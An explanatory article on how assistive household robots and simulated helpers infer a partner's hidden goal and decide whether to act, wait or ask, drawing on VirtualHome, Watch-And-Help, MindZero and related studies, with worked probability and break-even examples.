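# When an Uncertain Household Helper Should Act, Wait or Ask

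## The choice facing a household helper

An assistive household agent is a robot, or a character in a simulated home, that helps a person with a chore although nobody has told it exactly what the person wants. The usual example is two agents setting a table when only one of them knows which table it is and for how many people. The one who knows takes two forks from a cabinet. Plates will probably be next, so the other could fetch some, but it doesn't know whether to bring two or three, or whether they go on the dining table or the coffee table. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on home assistants that infer goals while they work, begins with nearly this scene.

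The partner is the person, or simulated person, whose goal the task serves and who knows that goal. Papers also use the terms "main agent", "principal" or "user". The helper is the artificial agent that assists without knowing the full goal. A goal is the end state the partner wants, such as three plates on the kitchen table. A subgoal is one piece of that state or a step towards it, such as one plate in the partner's hand. Because the helper does not know the goal for certain, it works from a belief, which in this literature means a list of possible goals with a probability for each.

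Instructions would remove the guesswork, but they take effort to give, and Patel and Chernova (2026) argue in *Robots That Take Initiative* that telling a robot every action does not scale. They sort assistance by how much the robot has to find out for itself. A reactive robot knows both the goal and how its partner will pursue it, while a collaborating robot knows only the goal. A robot giving what they call unprompted proactive assistance knows neither, like the helper with the forks and plates.

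### Reading a goal off behaviour

Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what somebody did and asks which goals would have made it a sensible thing to do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, a method for training language models to make such inferences quickly, write the rule as Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

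The last term is the helper's belief before it saw anything. The middle term is the chance that a partner with that goal would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to one.

Suppose the partner stands empty-handed in a kitchen where the clean plates and forks are in the dishwasher and some groceries are on the counter. The helper has three kinds of goal in mind. Then the partner walks to the dishwasher. With made-up but plausible figures, the update looks like this:

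| Possible goal | Belief before | Chance of walking to the dishwasher | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Put groceries in the fridge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Prepare a meal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.28, and dividing each by 0.28 gives the last column. Seeing one walk across the kitchen lowers the fridge's probability from 0.40 to 0.07. It stays above zero because people sometimes head the wrong way.

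The same walk gives the helper no evidence about which table the partner has in mind. Someone setting either the kitchen table or the coffee table would go to the dishwasher for plates, so the relative probability of those two goals doesn't change. Evidence changes the relative probability of two goals only when they predict different behaviour. In one simulated episode that Puig and colleagues describe, the partner was setting the kitchen table for three. The walk to the dishwasher at step 2 ruled out goals involving apples and salmon, and a fork in the partner's hand at step 8 made table setting clearly the most likely goal. The location became certain only at step 10, when the partner set off for the kitchen table, and the number of places became certain later still.

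The chances in the middle column often come from a model of a roughly sensible person. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−βQ). Here Q is the estimated effort, counted here in steps, of reaching the goal by way of that action, and β sets how reliably the partner prefers routes that take less effort. (Strictly, the action is a joint one, because their partner plans for both agents at once.) If going to the dishwasher first gets the table laid 4 steps sooner than going to the fridge first, a β of 0.5 makes the dishwasher e², or about 7.4, times as likely. A β of 0.1 makes it only 1.5 times as likely. Two helpers with different values of β can therefore form quite different beliefs from watching the same walk. The one with the higher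 β learns faster, but a detour misleads it more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this by treating β itself as uncertain.

They also warn against a subtler mistake, in which a helper that has stood still so far treats its own inaction as part of the partner's plan. It might then conclude that the partner must want something that requires no help. They propose that the helper update its beliefs about what the partner wants using only the partner's actions.

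### A visible world and a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the problem a general mathematical form, called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes repeated choice using a set of states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. The hidden-goal version adds a set of possible goals, from which the partner picks one at the start and keeps it to the end. The helper sees the whole state of the world and everything the partner does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and all rewards are measured from the partner's point of view, so the helper has no interests of its own.

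Assuming that the helper can see everything is a simplification, since real kitchens have closed cupboards. Fern and colleagues say that their approach would extend to a world the helper sees only in part. The assumption does isolate the difficulty of not knowing the partner's goal. If the helper knew the goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Because it does not, its best move depends on everything the partner has done so far, and its belief about the goal is a running summary of that history.

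For the household case, Puig and colleagues define the helper's reward as the probability, under its current belief, that the world now satisfies the partner's goal, minus the cost of the helper's action:

R = Σ b(g) × [1 if the world satisfies g, otherwise 0] − c(action)

The sum runs over the possible goals g, and b(g) is the belief in each. Patel and Chernova use a stricter standard, which compares what happened with what would have happened had the robot been absent. The score is the change in the value of the goals completed minus the change in effort. A helper that never affects anything scores zero, and one whose mistakes the partner has to undo can score below zero. Counting completed goals would miss the second case, since the table may end up correctly laid after the partner has carried every plate twice.

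At each turn the helper can act, wait or ask.

Acting changes the world. The helper fetches a plate, puts it on a table, hands it over, or returns it to the cupboard.

Fern and colleagues call waiting "noop", short for no operation. While the helper waits, the partner keeps working, and each action sharpens the helper's belief about the partner's goal. Fern and colleagues expect this to work well in many settings, because a goal-directed person's first few actions often reveal the goal even if the assistant does nothing. The drawback is that the partner spends that time doing work the helper might have taken over.

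Asking leaves the plates where they are and changes only what the helper knows. Fern and colleagues noted in 2014 that their framework could treat a question as an action taken purely to gather information, but they left questions out of their experiments. Ten years later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still listed clarifying questions as future work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes them. The user and helper share one reward, which is how well the final result fits the user's hidden intent, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving wrong help.

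They also allow for correction, the partner's feedback after the helper has acted wrongly, so the helper can learn by acting as well as by asking. A helper that sets a plate on the coffee table and hears "no, the kitchen" has learned the same fact it could have learned by asking, though the two approaches have different drawbacks. Earlier work on clarification mostly assumed that the exchange ends as soon as the assistant acts. This assumption makes every wrong action final, so asking looks better than it would if the partner could correct mistakes.

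The formulations still cover somewhat different situations. In the household tests of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user leaves all the physical work to the agent, so the agent has no busy partner to watch or get in the way of. In the table-setting simulations of Puig and colleagues, the partner works throughout, but the helper cannot ask questions.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy for a hidden-goal process is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method. But their proof relies on a partner whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over. A person fetching plates reveals more than that, which is why most practical helpers get by with looking only one or a few steps ahead. It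 also makes that shortcut more defensible in a kitchen than the theorem alone would suggest.

### VirtualHome and the Online Watch-And-Help task

Much of the evidence on such helpers comes from the simulator VirtualHome. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to describe everyday chores and then write them as programs, including the steps a person would leave unsaid. A program for watching television, for example, consisted of walking to the television, switching it on, walking to the sofa, sitting and watching. The researchers collected 2,821 programs, averaging about 12 steps each. They then used a video-game engine to animate the 12 most frequent actions in six furnished homes, which held an average of 357 objects each.

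That first version was for directing a single character. VirtualHome-Social, a version for several characters, followed two years later with a challenge called *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020). In the challenge, the helper watches one complete demonstration of the partner's task, then helps with the same task in a different apartment. Both characters act at the same time, and neither can walk more than one metre in a step. A planning program controls the partner. It is given the goal and makes a new plan at every step, so the partner responds to what the helper has just done. A human can also play the partner.

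Online Watch-And-Help, which Puig, Shu and their co-authors introduced alongside the NOPA helper in 2023, takes the demonstration away. The helper now has to infer the goal from the very task it is helping with, and every step it spends making up its mind is a step of the task gone. Goals are counted placements of objects. "Two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table" is a typical one from the original challenge, and any two plates will do. The online version draws its goals from five types of task:

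| Task | What the partner wants | Distinct goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set table | 1 to 3 each of plates, forks and one kind of glass, on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Load dishwasher | 3 to 7 items, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock fridge | 3 to 7 items, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare meal | 1 to 3 each of salmon, apples and one dessert, on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
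| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips, on the coffee table | 1 |

There are 661 possible goals in total, and the helper does not know which type of task it is looking at. It may also be unsure which objects the partner needs, how many of them, and where they should go. These uncertainties vary by task type. When loading the dishwasher, the destination is fixed but the contents vary widely. Table setting has few goals, but both the number of objects and their destination are uncertain. The numbers of plates, forks and glasses always match, which is not always true in real households, so a helper that sees a third fork come out learns how many plates to bring.

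The score is speedup, which compares how long the partner needs with and without the helper:

speedup = (steps alone ÷ steps together) − 1

If the partner needs 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 100/80 − 1 = 0.25, or 25%. A speedup of zero means the helper made no difference, and a negative speedup means the partner would have been faster alone. Zhang and colleagues used the same task in 2026 and included a helper that worked towards a randomly chosen goal. Its average speedup was −2.2%.

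Speedup is a ratio, so it gives gains more weight than equal losses. Saving 20 steps out of 100 scores +0.25, while wasting 20 scores only −0.17. A helper that does each once has saved its partner no steps overall, yet its average speedup is about +0.04. Speedup also leaves out anything that doesn't take up steps, such as the annoyance of an interruption. Counting steps saved and lost is safer for deciding what to do next.

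### Three plates and two tables

We can compare acting, waiting and asking with a small example in that unit. The partner wants three plates on a table, and the helper knows the number of plates but not which table. It gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.7 and the coffee table 0.3, perhaps because this partner usually eats in the kitchen.

If the helper puts the plates on the right table now, the partner finishes 20 steps sooner than they would have alone. If it puts them on the wrong table, the partner finishes 30 steps later than they would have alone, because they have to notice the mistake, walk over and carry the plates back. Doing nothing counts as zero. Each step the helper waits reduces the saving by one step, so correct help saves 15 steps if it comes after 5 steps and none if it comes after 20. A wrong placement adds 30 steps whenever it happens.

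The numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. A partner who needs 100 steps alone finishes in 80 with the right table and 130 with the wrong one. The loss from the mistake is 50% larger than the gain when measured in steps, but the comparison depends on the unit. The corresponding speedups are +0.25 and −0.23, which make the loss look slightly smaller than the gain.

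## How a mistaken guess gets in the partner's way

In the three-plate example, the partner lost 30 steps because plates were on the wrong table. Helpers can also slow their partners in other ways. The table below groups these by what the helper physically does and gives a sign of each that someone watching the kitchen could spot. It covers only effects on the partner, though a helper can also get in the way of other people in the home.

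| What the helper does | Household case | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes finished work | The partner puts a wine glass on the table and the helper moves it to the dishwasher | The same object goes back and forth |
| Misplaces something | The helper leaves the plates on the coffee table when the partner is laying the kitchen table | The partner picks up what the helper has just put down |
| Holds what the partner needs | The helper walks around with the last clean fork | The partner follows the helper or stands waiting |
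| Blocks the way | The helper stops in front of the open fridge | The partner halts or takes a detour |
| Moves something unseen | The helper empties a cabinet while the partner is in another room | The partner opens the cabinet and leaves with empty hands |
| Keeps changing direction | The helper heads for the plates, turns towards the fridge, then turns back | The helper walks a lot and delivers nothing |

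When the helper misplaces an object, the partner usually has to correct it only once. Undoing the partner's work can go on much longer, because a helper whose belief hasn't changed still has a reason to move the glass after the partner puts it back. Changing direction does the least damage if the helper never picks anything up, since the partner is left roughly where they would have been alone. It does more damage if the helper drops things halfway.

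Even when the helper has the goal right, it can hold something the partner needs, block the partner's way or move objects unseen. In the slides for *Watch-And-Help*, Puig and colleagues show a partner who wants to put two apples and a cupcake in the fridge. The partner walks back to a cabinet for an apple that the helper has already taken. The helper may well have been carrying it to the fridge, but the partner still makes a wasted trip. The natural remedy is to tell the partner where the apple went. *MindHelper* (2026) sets robots this kind of task, but the robot should correct a person's outdated belief about where something is only when that belief is holding the person up.

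Even a robot that has been told the goal can still slow its partner down. In *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated chores, both the person and the robot were told the task. In trials with 129 participants, people working alone needed 3,047 simulation steps on average, and two people together needed 2,370. A person paired with a robot run by a language model needed 4,268 steps, or 3,443 with a smaller model that the researchers had trained on successful runs. The robot with the smaller model did 26% of the subtasks, but the pair still needed 13% more steps than a person working alone.

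Slow decisions probably explain part of the slowdown, since the smaller model decided 8.6 times faster and also delayed people less. Poor coordination seems to explain more. In runs with simulated partners, Chang and colleagues saw helpers undo completed steps, put things on the wrong furniture and repeat work their partner had already done. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024, so the measured slowdown is out of date.

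### The same planner with right and wrong goals

The main early evidence on wrong goals comes from *Watch-And-Help* (Puig and colleagues, 2021), in which the helper first watches a demonstration. The researchers used 1,011 tasks for training and 100 new ones for the main test, and ran each test task five times. Each goal combined two to eight kinds of requirement. The pair failed if they took more than 250 steps. Neither character could see into other rooms or closed containers.

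The strongest helper was a two-level planner, which picked the next object to place and then worked out the movements. A hybrid helper learned by trial and error which object to place next but left the movements to the planner. A third helper learned both levels, and a fourth took random actions. The researchers also ran the two-level planner with three sources of goals: the partner's true goal, the goal inferred from the demonstration, and a random goal.

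When given the true goal, the planner was the best of the ordinary helpers. This version also used the partner's plan to skip whatever the partner was about to do, so its lead came partly from avoiding duplicate work. With inferred goals, the planner and the hybrid both still helped effectively. The inference was quite good, as 85% of the goal pieces it named were right and it found 96% of the real ones.

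When given a random goal, the same planner did harm. It often undid what the partner had achieved, and the two had conflicting goals in 40% of episodes. The figure rose to 65% for putting away groceries and preparing a meal. The helper that took random actions was much less of a problem. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between having it and having no helper (p = 0.17), and it sometimes sped things up by opening a cabinet and showing the partner what was inside. A wrong belief does more harm when the helper is skilled, because a planner that can reliably carry a glass to the dishwasher will do so whether or not the glass belongs there.

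A second test set combined two chores in each goal, such as stocking the fridge and washing up. The inference did much worse on these goals. Of the parts it named, 68% were right, and it found only 64% of the real ones. The partner alone finished 95.4% of these tasks. With the planner helping, the average speedup was 21%, but the pair finished only 88.6% of the tasks, so the speedup alone doesn't show that the helper made some tasks fail.

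The researchers then replaced the simulated partner with people. Six participants did 30 of the tasks alone as a baseline. Another twelve took part in 90 trials, each with the planner, the hybrid or the planner with random goals as the helper. Afterwards they rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how well it knew the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated partner, and the ratings agreed with the measured performance.

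People differed from the simulated partner in one way, as a trial with a wine glass shows. The partner wanted the glass on the dinner table, but the helper wrongly believed it should go in the dishwasher. The simulated partner and the helper kept moving the glass back and forth between the two places. A real player placed everything else first and left the glass until the end, which worked because the task ends as soon as every item is in place. As a result, the random-goal helper had a higher success rate with people than with the simulated partner.

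Chang and colleagues found something similar three years later, when people working with language-model helpers finished 91% to 92% of tasks because they adapted to the helpers' mistakes. Tests with a simulated partner that cannot adapt will overstate how often a bad helper makes the task fail. The success rate with people understates how much a bad helper gets in the way, because it leaves out the effort of working around the helper.

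### Partners who put things back

The loop can become much worse over several weeks. Patel and Chernova simulated households in which a robot tries to anticipate the user's routines and move objects in advance, with two kinds of simulated user. One follows a script and fetches each object from wherever the robot left it. The other uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to decide whether to accept a move, undo it, or take the object where the user needs it.

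The researchers counted the actions the robot saved minus the extra actions the user took to undo its moves. They separately counted actions the user still had to take but in a changed form, such as getting the cereal bowl from the wrong shelf. They kept the two counts apart because searching for a bowl can burden the user more than an ordinary move, and how much more depends on the person. All figures are percentages of the number of actions the user would have taken without a robot.

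| Helper | Net saved, responsive user | Changed, responsive user | Net saved, scripted user | Changed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Plain language model | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier methods that predict where household objects will go next. The plain language model is GPT-4o-mini with a prompt, and GAP is Patel and Chernova's own method. A net saving of −159.9% means a user who would have needed 100 actions alone needed about 260 with the robot. The scripted user never undoes anything, so the same robot looks helpful in the third column. Its mistakes appear only in the fourth column, which shows that it disturbs nearly half of the user's actions.

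A real person would switch off such a robot long before it reached −160%, so the number is not a forecast for a real home. It does show how errors compound, because each wrong move puts the house into a state the robot has rarely seen, where it is more likely to be wrong again. The researchers also retrained the helpers every five days on records that included the robot's own moves. Leaving out the moves the user had rejected made the results worse. With the scripted user, it cut net savings by 14.3 percentage points, perhaps because the remaining records looked less like the house the robot was working in.

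### MindZero and training a helper to keep several guesses

Zhang and colleagues tackled the helper's belief itself. Their method, MindZero, trains a small language model to list several possible goals at every step and give each a probability. In the household version it lists ten. Nobody tells it the correct goal, during training or afterwards. A much larger language model judges how well each proposed goal explains what the partner has done, and how plausible it is as a chore. The small model's reward is:

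reward = Σ q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q × log q

Here q is the probability the model gives to each goal on its list. The first sum is larger when the model gives more probability to goals that fit the evidence. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy, which grows as the probabilities spread out. To see why entropy matters, suppose that P(actions | goal) × P(goal) is 0.14 for the kitchen table and 0.06 for the coffee table, the same 0.7 to 0.3 split as before.

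| Kitchen / coffee table | First sum | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.0 | −1.97 | 0.00 | −1.97 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | −2.22 | 0.61 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −2.39 | 0.69 | −1.70 |

With entropy included, the best answer is exactly the split that Bayes' theorem gives. If entropy is left out, only the first column of numbers counts and the best answer is to assign all the probability to the kitchen table, so training a model that way encourages overconfidence.

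During training, the model produces 32 answers to each situation, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm strengthens the ones with higher rewards. After training, it needs only one pass to produce its list, so it is fast enough to follow a partner in real time. The helper then passes the list to the NOPA planner, which uses it to choose what to do.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Online Watch-And-Help and in a simpler grid world. In the grid world the partner wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and the helper has to work out which two. The table gives speedups in percent.

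| Source of the goal guesses | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Best untrained small model | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, a large open model | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| Best MindZero model | 19.1 | 24.5 |

The best household model was trained from Qwen3-4B, which had a speedup of 2.3% before the training. Its lead over Gemini-3-Flash is too small to mean much, because the household test had only 16 episodes with three runs each. One of the two test apartments was also used for training. The method's results also depend on the starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the speedup reached only 4.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the poor examples they had used to teach that model the answer format.

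GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash date from late 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger models, for which there seem to be no published results on this task as of December 2026. The researchers also ran the large models without extended reasoning, because the helper has to decide quickly. We therefore can't tell from the table how a current model would do.

The comparisons within MindZero are more informative, because each changes only one part of the training and keeps the starting model and test the same. Removing the check on whether a goal is a plausible chore lowered the speedup from 19.1% to 17.0%. Without that check, a model can get a good score by proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, since such a goal explains almost anything the partner does. Allowing only one goal instead of several lowered the speedup to 10.3%. Early in an episode the partner has done very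 little, and a helper with only one guess can commit to it too soon.

Removing the entropy term lowered the speedup furthest, to 5.2%, even though the model could still list several goals. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a model tends to put nearly all its confidence in one goal too early. There were too few episodes to conclude that a badly weighted list is worse than a single guess, but a long list isn't enough unless its probabilities reflect the evidence.

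#### The grid world

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash have zeros in the grid world because their goal predictions changed constantly. The helper kept turning around and failed to pick up an object before the partner had finished, so it did no damage but also gave no help.

These models' guesses were also poor for most of the episode and improved only near the end, so sticking to an early guess would often have meant delivering the wrong object. In a separate test, the models had to say which of two objects the partner had in mind. GPT-5.2 was right 50.7% of the time, about the same as chance, and Gemini-3-Flash 68.0%.

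MindZero's advantage in the grid world may also be somewhat inflated. Its prompt included the fact that the partner always fetches the nearer object first and an instruction to list the objects in that order. The prompts for the untrained models had no such instruction. The household comparison is a better guide to how much the training itself contributes.

#### The trial with people

Twelve students then played the partner in four household tasks, alone and with three versions of the helper. The average speedup was 19.7% with MindZero, 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash and 2.6% with the untrained Qwen3-4B. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not significant (p = 0.24), but four tasks would be too few to detect any but a large difference.

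| Task | Steps alone | Steps with untrained Qwen3-4B | Steps with MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 |

The untrained model slowed people down in two of the four tasks. Over all four, it saved about 2 steps out of 278, or less than 1%. The reported speedup of 2.6% is higher because that measure gives gains more weight than losses. MindZero used the same underlying model and planner, and it saved steps on every task.

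### Wrong, overconfident and unstable beliefs

The results point to three different faults in a helper's belief. They can look alike, since any of them can result in a plate on the wrong table, but they need different fixes.

A helper's belief is wrong when it gives the partner's actual goal too little probability, as when the partner is laying the kitchen table and the helper gives the coffee table a probability of 0.9. *AvE* (2020), a paper on assisting people without inferring their goals, describes two ways this can happen. The helper may have a poor model of how people act and misread an ordinary detour, or its list of candidate goals may not include the true one. A missing goal is harder to recover from, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability that starts at zero. The helper needs a way to add new goals when none on its list fits what the partner is doing.

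The helper also needs to learn from being corrected. Puig and colleagues pointed out that a partner reversing the helper's move is evidence that the helper has the wrong goal, but their own helpers fixed the goal after the demonstration and couldn't use that evidence. GAP keeps many guesses about the user's goals at once. When the user exactly reverses one of its placements, it cuts the weight of every guess under which that placement counted as done, multiplying it by ε/(ε + p), where ε is 0.001 and p is how likely the placement had seemed. If p was 0.2, those guesses keep about 0.5% of their weight. The helper also avoids repeating the rejected move for a while that day, which would have ended the conflict over the wine glass.

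A helper can favour the likeliest goal and still do harm if it is overconfident. Suppose the partner eats in the kitchen seven nights out of ten, and every night the helper gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.99. On three nights out of ten, it will put the plates in the wrong place while almost certain that it is right. Getting better at picking the likeliest table won't help, because the helper already picks it. Instead, the helper needs to keep several goals in play with accurate probabilities, which MindZero's entropy term encourages. A designer can check the probabilities by collecting every case where the helper gave a goal 0.9 and seeing whether that goal was right about nine times in ten. Accuracy matters because the helper will compare each probability with a break-even point, above which helping towards that goal is better than doing nothing. If the probability is inflated,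 the helper may act when doing nothing would be better.

An unstable belief changes more than the evidence does. The helper might give the kitchen table a probability of 0.9 at one step, 0.2 at the next and 0.8 after that, while the partner is still standing at the dishwasher. In a log, this instability appears as a change in the most likely goal when the partner has done nothing to distinguish the two goals. A designer can fix this by carrying the belief forward, so that each new action adjusts the old probabilities instead of prompting a fresh guess. In the household tests, Zhang and colleagues used a filter that maintained the goal guesses from step to step, which may be one reason Gemini-3-Flash did well there and gave no help in the grid world. A designer can also make the helper finish a short errand, such as picking up a plate it has already reached, unless the evidence against the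 errand becomes strong.

Too much of this would create a new problem, because people sometimes change their minds. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with robots whose human partners switch goals partway through a task. If the partner picks up the forks from the kitchen table and carries them to the coffee table, the helper should switch to the coffee table too.

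## Working out whether to act now or wait

Even with accurate probabilities, a helper has to decide how sure it must be before it touches anything. Let B be the number of steps that correct help saves the partner, and H the number of steps that wrong help costs them. Let c be the helper's own cost, such as battery charge or wear, also counted in steps. If a goal has probability p, helping towards it is worth, on average,

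pB − (1 − p)H − c

Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is better when pB + pH is greater than H + c, which means when p is greater than

p* = (H + c) ÷ (B + H)

This p* is the break-even probability. In the three-plate example, B is 20, H is 30 and c is zero, so p* is 30/50, or 0.6. The helper gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.7, so putting the plates there gains 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 steps on average, while putting them on the coffee table loses 15. If that probability were between 0.4 and 0.6, neither table would reach the break-even point, and the helper should leave the plates alone.

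The c steps count against helping whether the helper's guess is right or wrong. If c were 2 steps, the break-even probability would rise to 0.64, and if c were larger than B, helping wouldn't be justified even if the helper were certain. When c is zero, the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of harm to saving. The table keeps the saving at 20 steps and uses made-up harms.

| Mistake | Harm in steps | Break-even probability |
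|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong cabinet | 5 | 0.20 |
| Bringing the wrong glasses | 20 | 0.50 |
| Putting three plates on the wrong table | 30 | 0.60 |
| Clearing away something still in use | 60 | 0.75 |
| Starting to cook the wrong dish | 180 | 0.90 |

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived the same threshold for LookOut, an assistant that estimated from an email whether its reader would want to open the calendar. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the assistant acts and whether the user wants the service. B is then the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants the service, and H is the difference when they don't.

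Separating the outcomes this way shows how the threshold changes with the situation. An unwanted interruption is worse for somebody deep in another task, which raises both H and the threshold. Going without help is worse for somebody in a hurry, which raises B and lowers the threshold. A household helper should therefore be more certain before acting when its partner is carrying a hot pan than when guests are at the door and the table isn't set.

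### What waiting is worth

The break-even probability compares acting now with never helping at all. Usually the helper can also watch a little longer and help then.

Suppose the partner's next moves will show which table is the right one after k steps. The helper can then put the plates there and save 20 − k steps. Acting now is worth 5 steps, so waiting is better when k is under 15. Even though a helper with a belief of 0.7 is past the break-even point, it should wait if the partner is about to pick up a plate and walk.

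More generally, waiting for a clue that settles the matter is better when k is less than (1 − p)(B + H). Turning this round gives the belief the helper needs before acting at once:

| Steps until the partner reveals the table | Belief needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.70 |
| 20 or more | 0.60 |

A clue that comes after 20 steps is no use because there is nothing left to save, so the ordinary break-even probability applies. In the simulated table-setting episode described earlier, the partner set off for the kitchen table at step 10. With the numbers used here, a helper that could foresee that timing would wait unless it was already more than 80% sure.

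Real clues are often weaker. Suppose that after 5 steps the partner turns towards one of the tables, and that people turn towards the table they are setting 80% of the time. If the partner turns to the kitchen table, the helper's probability for that table rises from 0.7 to 0.90. If the partner turns to the coffee table, its probability rises from 0.3 to only 0.63. By then correct help saves 15 steps instead of 20, which raises the break-even probability to 30/45, or 0.67, so the helper should do nothing if the partner turns to the coffee table. Averaged over both cases, waiting saves 6.6 steps, a little more than the 5 saved by acting at once. If the same clue took 8 steps to arrive, waiting would save only 4.9, and the helper should act now.

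If the clue is right only 60% of the time, the helper gains nothing by waiting for it. Even if the clue came immediately, the helper's probability for the kitchen table would be either 0.78 or 0.61, depending on the clue. Both are above 0.6, so the helper would put the plates there either way. Before deciding to watch, a helper should check whether anything it might see would change what it does.

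Sometimes the clue never comes. If the belief stays at 0.7, each step of waiting reduces the value of acting by 0.7 steps, and after 8 steps acting is no longer worthwhile. A helper that always waits for certainty can therefore give no help when a prompt guess would have been a good bet. But the helper doesn't need to be confident that a clue is coming to justify waiting. If each step has a 5% chance of revealing the table, waiting one more step is worth very slightly more than acting at once, because a wrong placement loses so many steps.

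Patel and Chernova criticize helpers that infer a user's goal and wait to act until they are confident about it. With many possible goals, this can take so long that no time is left to help. Acting late also limited how much a robot could help in their own experiments. As an upper limit, they simulated a robot that knew every move the user would make and acted exactly one time step ahead. It saved only 44.4% of the actions of a user who responded to the robot, and 51.3% for a user who followed a script, because the user often made several moves within one time step and the robot couldn't get ahead of all of them.

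A helper that acts earlier has to guess more. Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, also prepares for goals the user hasn't started on. With the responsive user, about a quarter of its moves were of this kind, and 53% of those were right, compared with 62% of moves that served a goal already under way. If a right move saves the user one action and a wrong move adds one, moves must be right more than half the time to help overall, so the early moves saved only slightly more actions than they added.

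Help can also come before the partner is ready for it. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar, and found that they wanted more time with longer messages. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with those messages. A kitchen helper that is certain about the table may likewise do better to wait until the partner has finished wiping it.

### Fern and colleagues' two shortcuts

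To judge properly how much waiting is worth, a helper would have to consider every clue that might come, what it would do after each one, and what clues might follow. This makes the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues hard to solve exactly, so they use two shortcuts instead.

The first averages over goals. For each goal g, the helper works out Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a in situation s and then helping as well as possible with g known. It then picks the action with the highest

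Σ P(g) × Q(s, a, g)

where P(g) is its current belief in g. This treats all doubt about the goal as if it will vanish after the next action.

The second shortcut is a rollout, in which the helper simulates taking one action and then leaving the partner to finish without further help. It averages the results over its belief.

In the three-plate example, averaging gives one step of waiting a value of 19 because it assumes the table will be known by then. The helper therefore acts only when it is more than 98% sure, which is too late when clues are slow to arrive. The rollout gives waiting a value of zero because no help would follow, so the helper acts as soon as its belief passes 0.6, which is too early when a clue is close.

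Fern and colleagues tried both with 12 computer-science students in two simple games. They told the players which goal to pursue because, according to a 2006 version of the paper, people in earlier informal trials had changed their goals partway through.

In the doorman game, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect something such as wood or gold, and has to open a door to leave each square. The helper can open one door before each move. Opening a wrong door has no downside for the player, so H and c are both zero, the break-even probability is zero, and the helper should always open a door. Compared with the best possible route without help, players needed 55% fewer actions with the rollout helper and 51% fewer with the averaging one. Opening doors at random would have cut the number of actions by 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%. Ordinary players don't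 always find the best route, so these figures probably understate the benefit to them.

In the kitchen game, the player makes one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves, and if the helper fetches a wrong ingredient, the player has to put it back. The averaging helper waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, and saved 54% of the player's actions. The rollout helper fetched things sooner and saved 64%. This fits the break-even formula, since putting back one ingredient is a small harm that doesn't justify much waiting. But in the 2006 version, which had seven recipes and used a cruder approximation for the averaging helper, both helpers saved about 40%, with no significant difference between them. The advantage of acting sooner seems to depend on the details of the game.

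Fern and colleagues also let simulated helpers look two or three moves ahead before applying the rollout. In the doorman game, looking ahead raised the saving from 54% to as much as 62%, but each decision took up to 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, it made hardly any difference.

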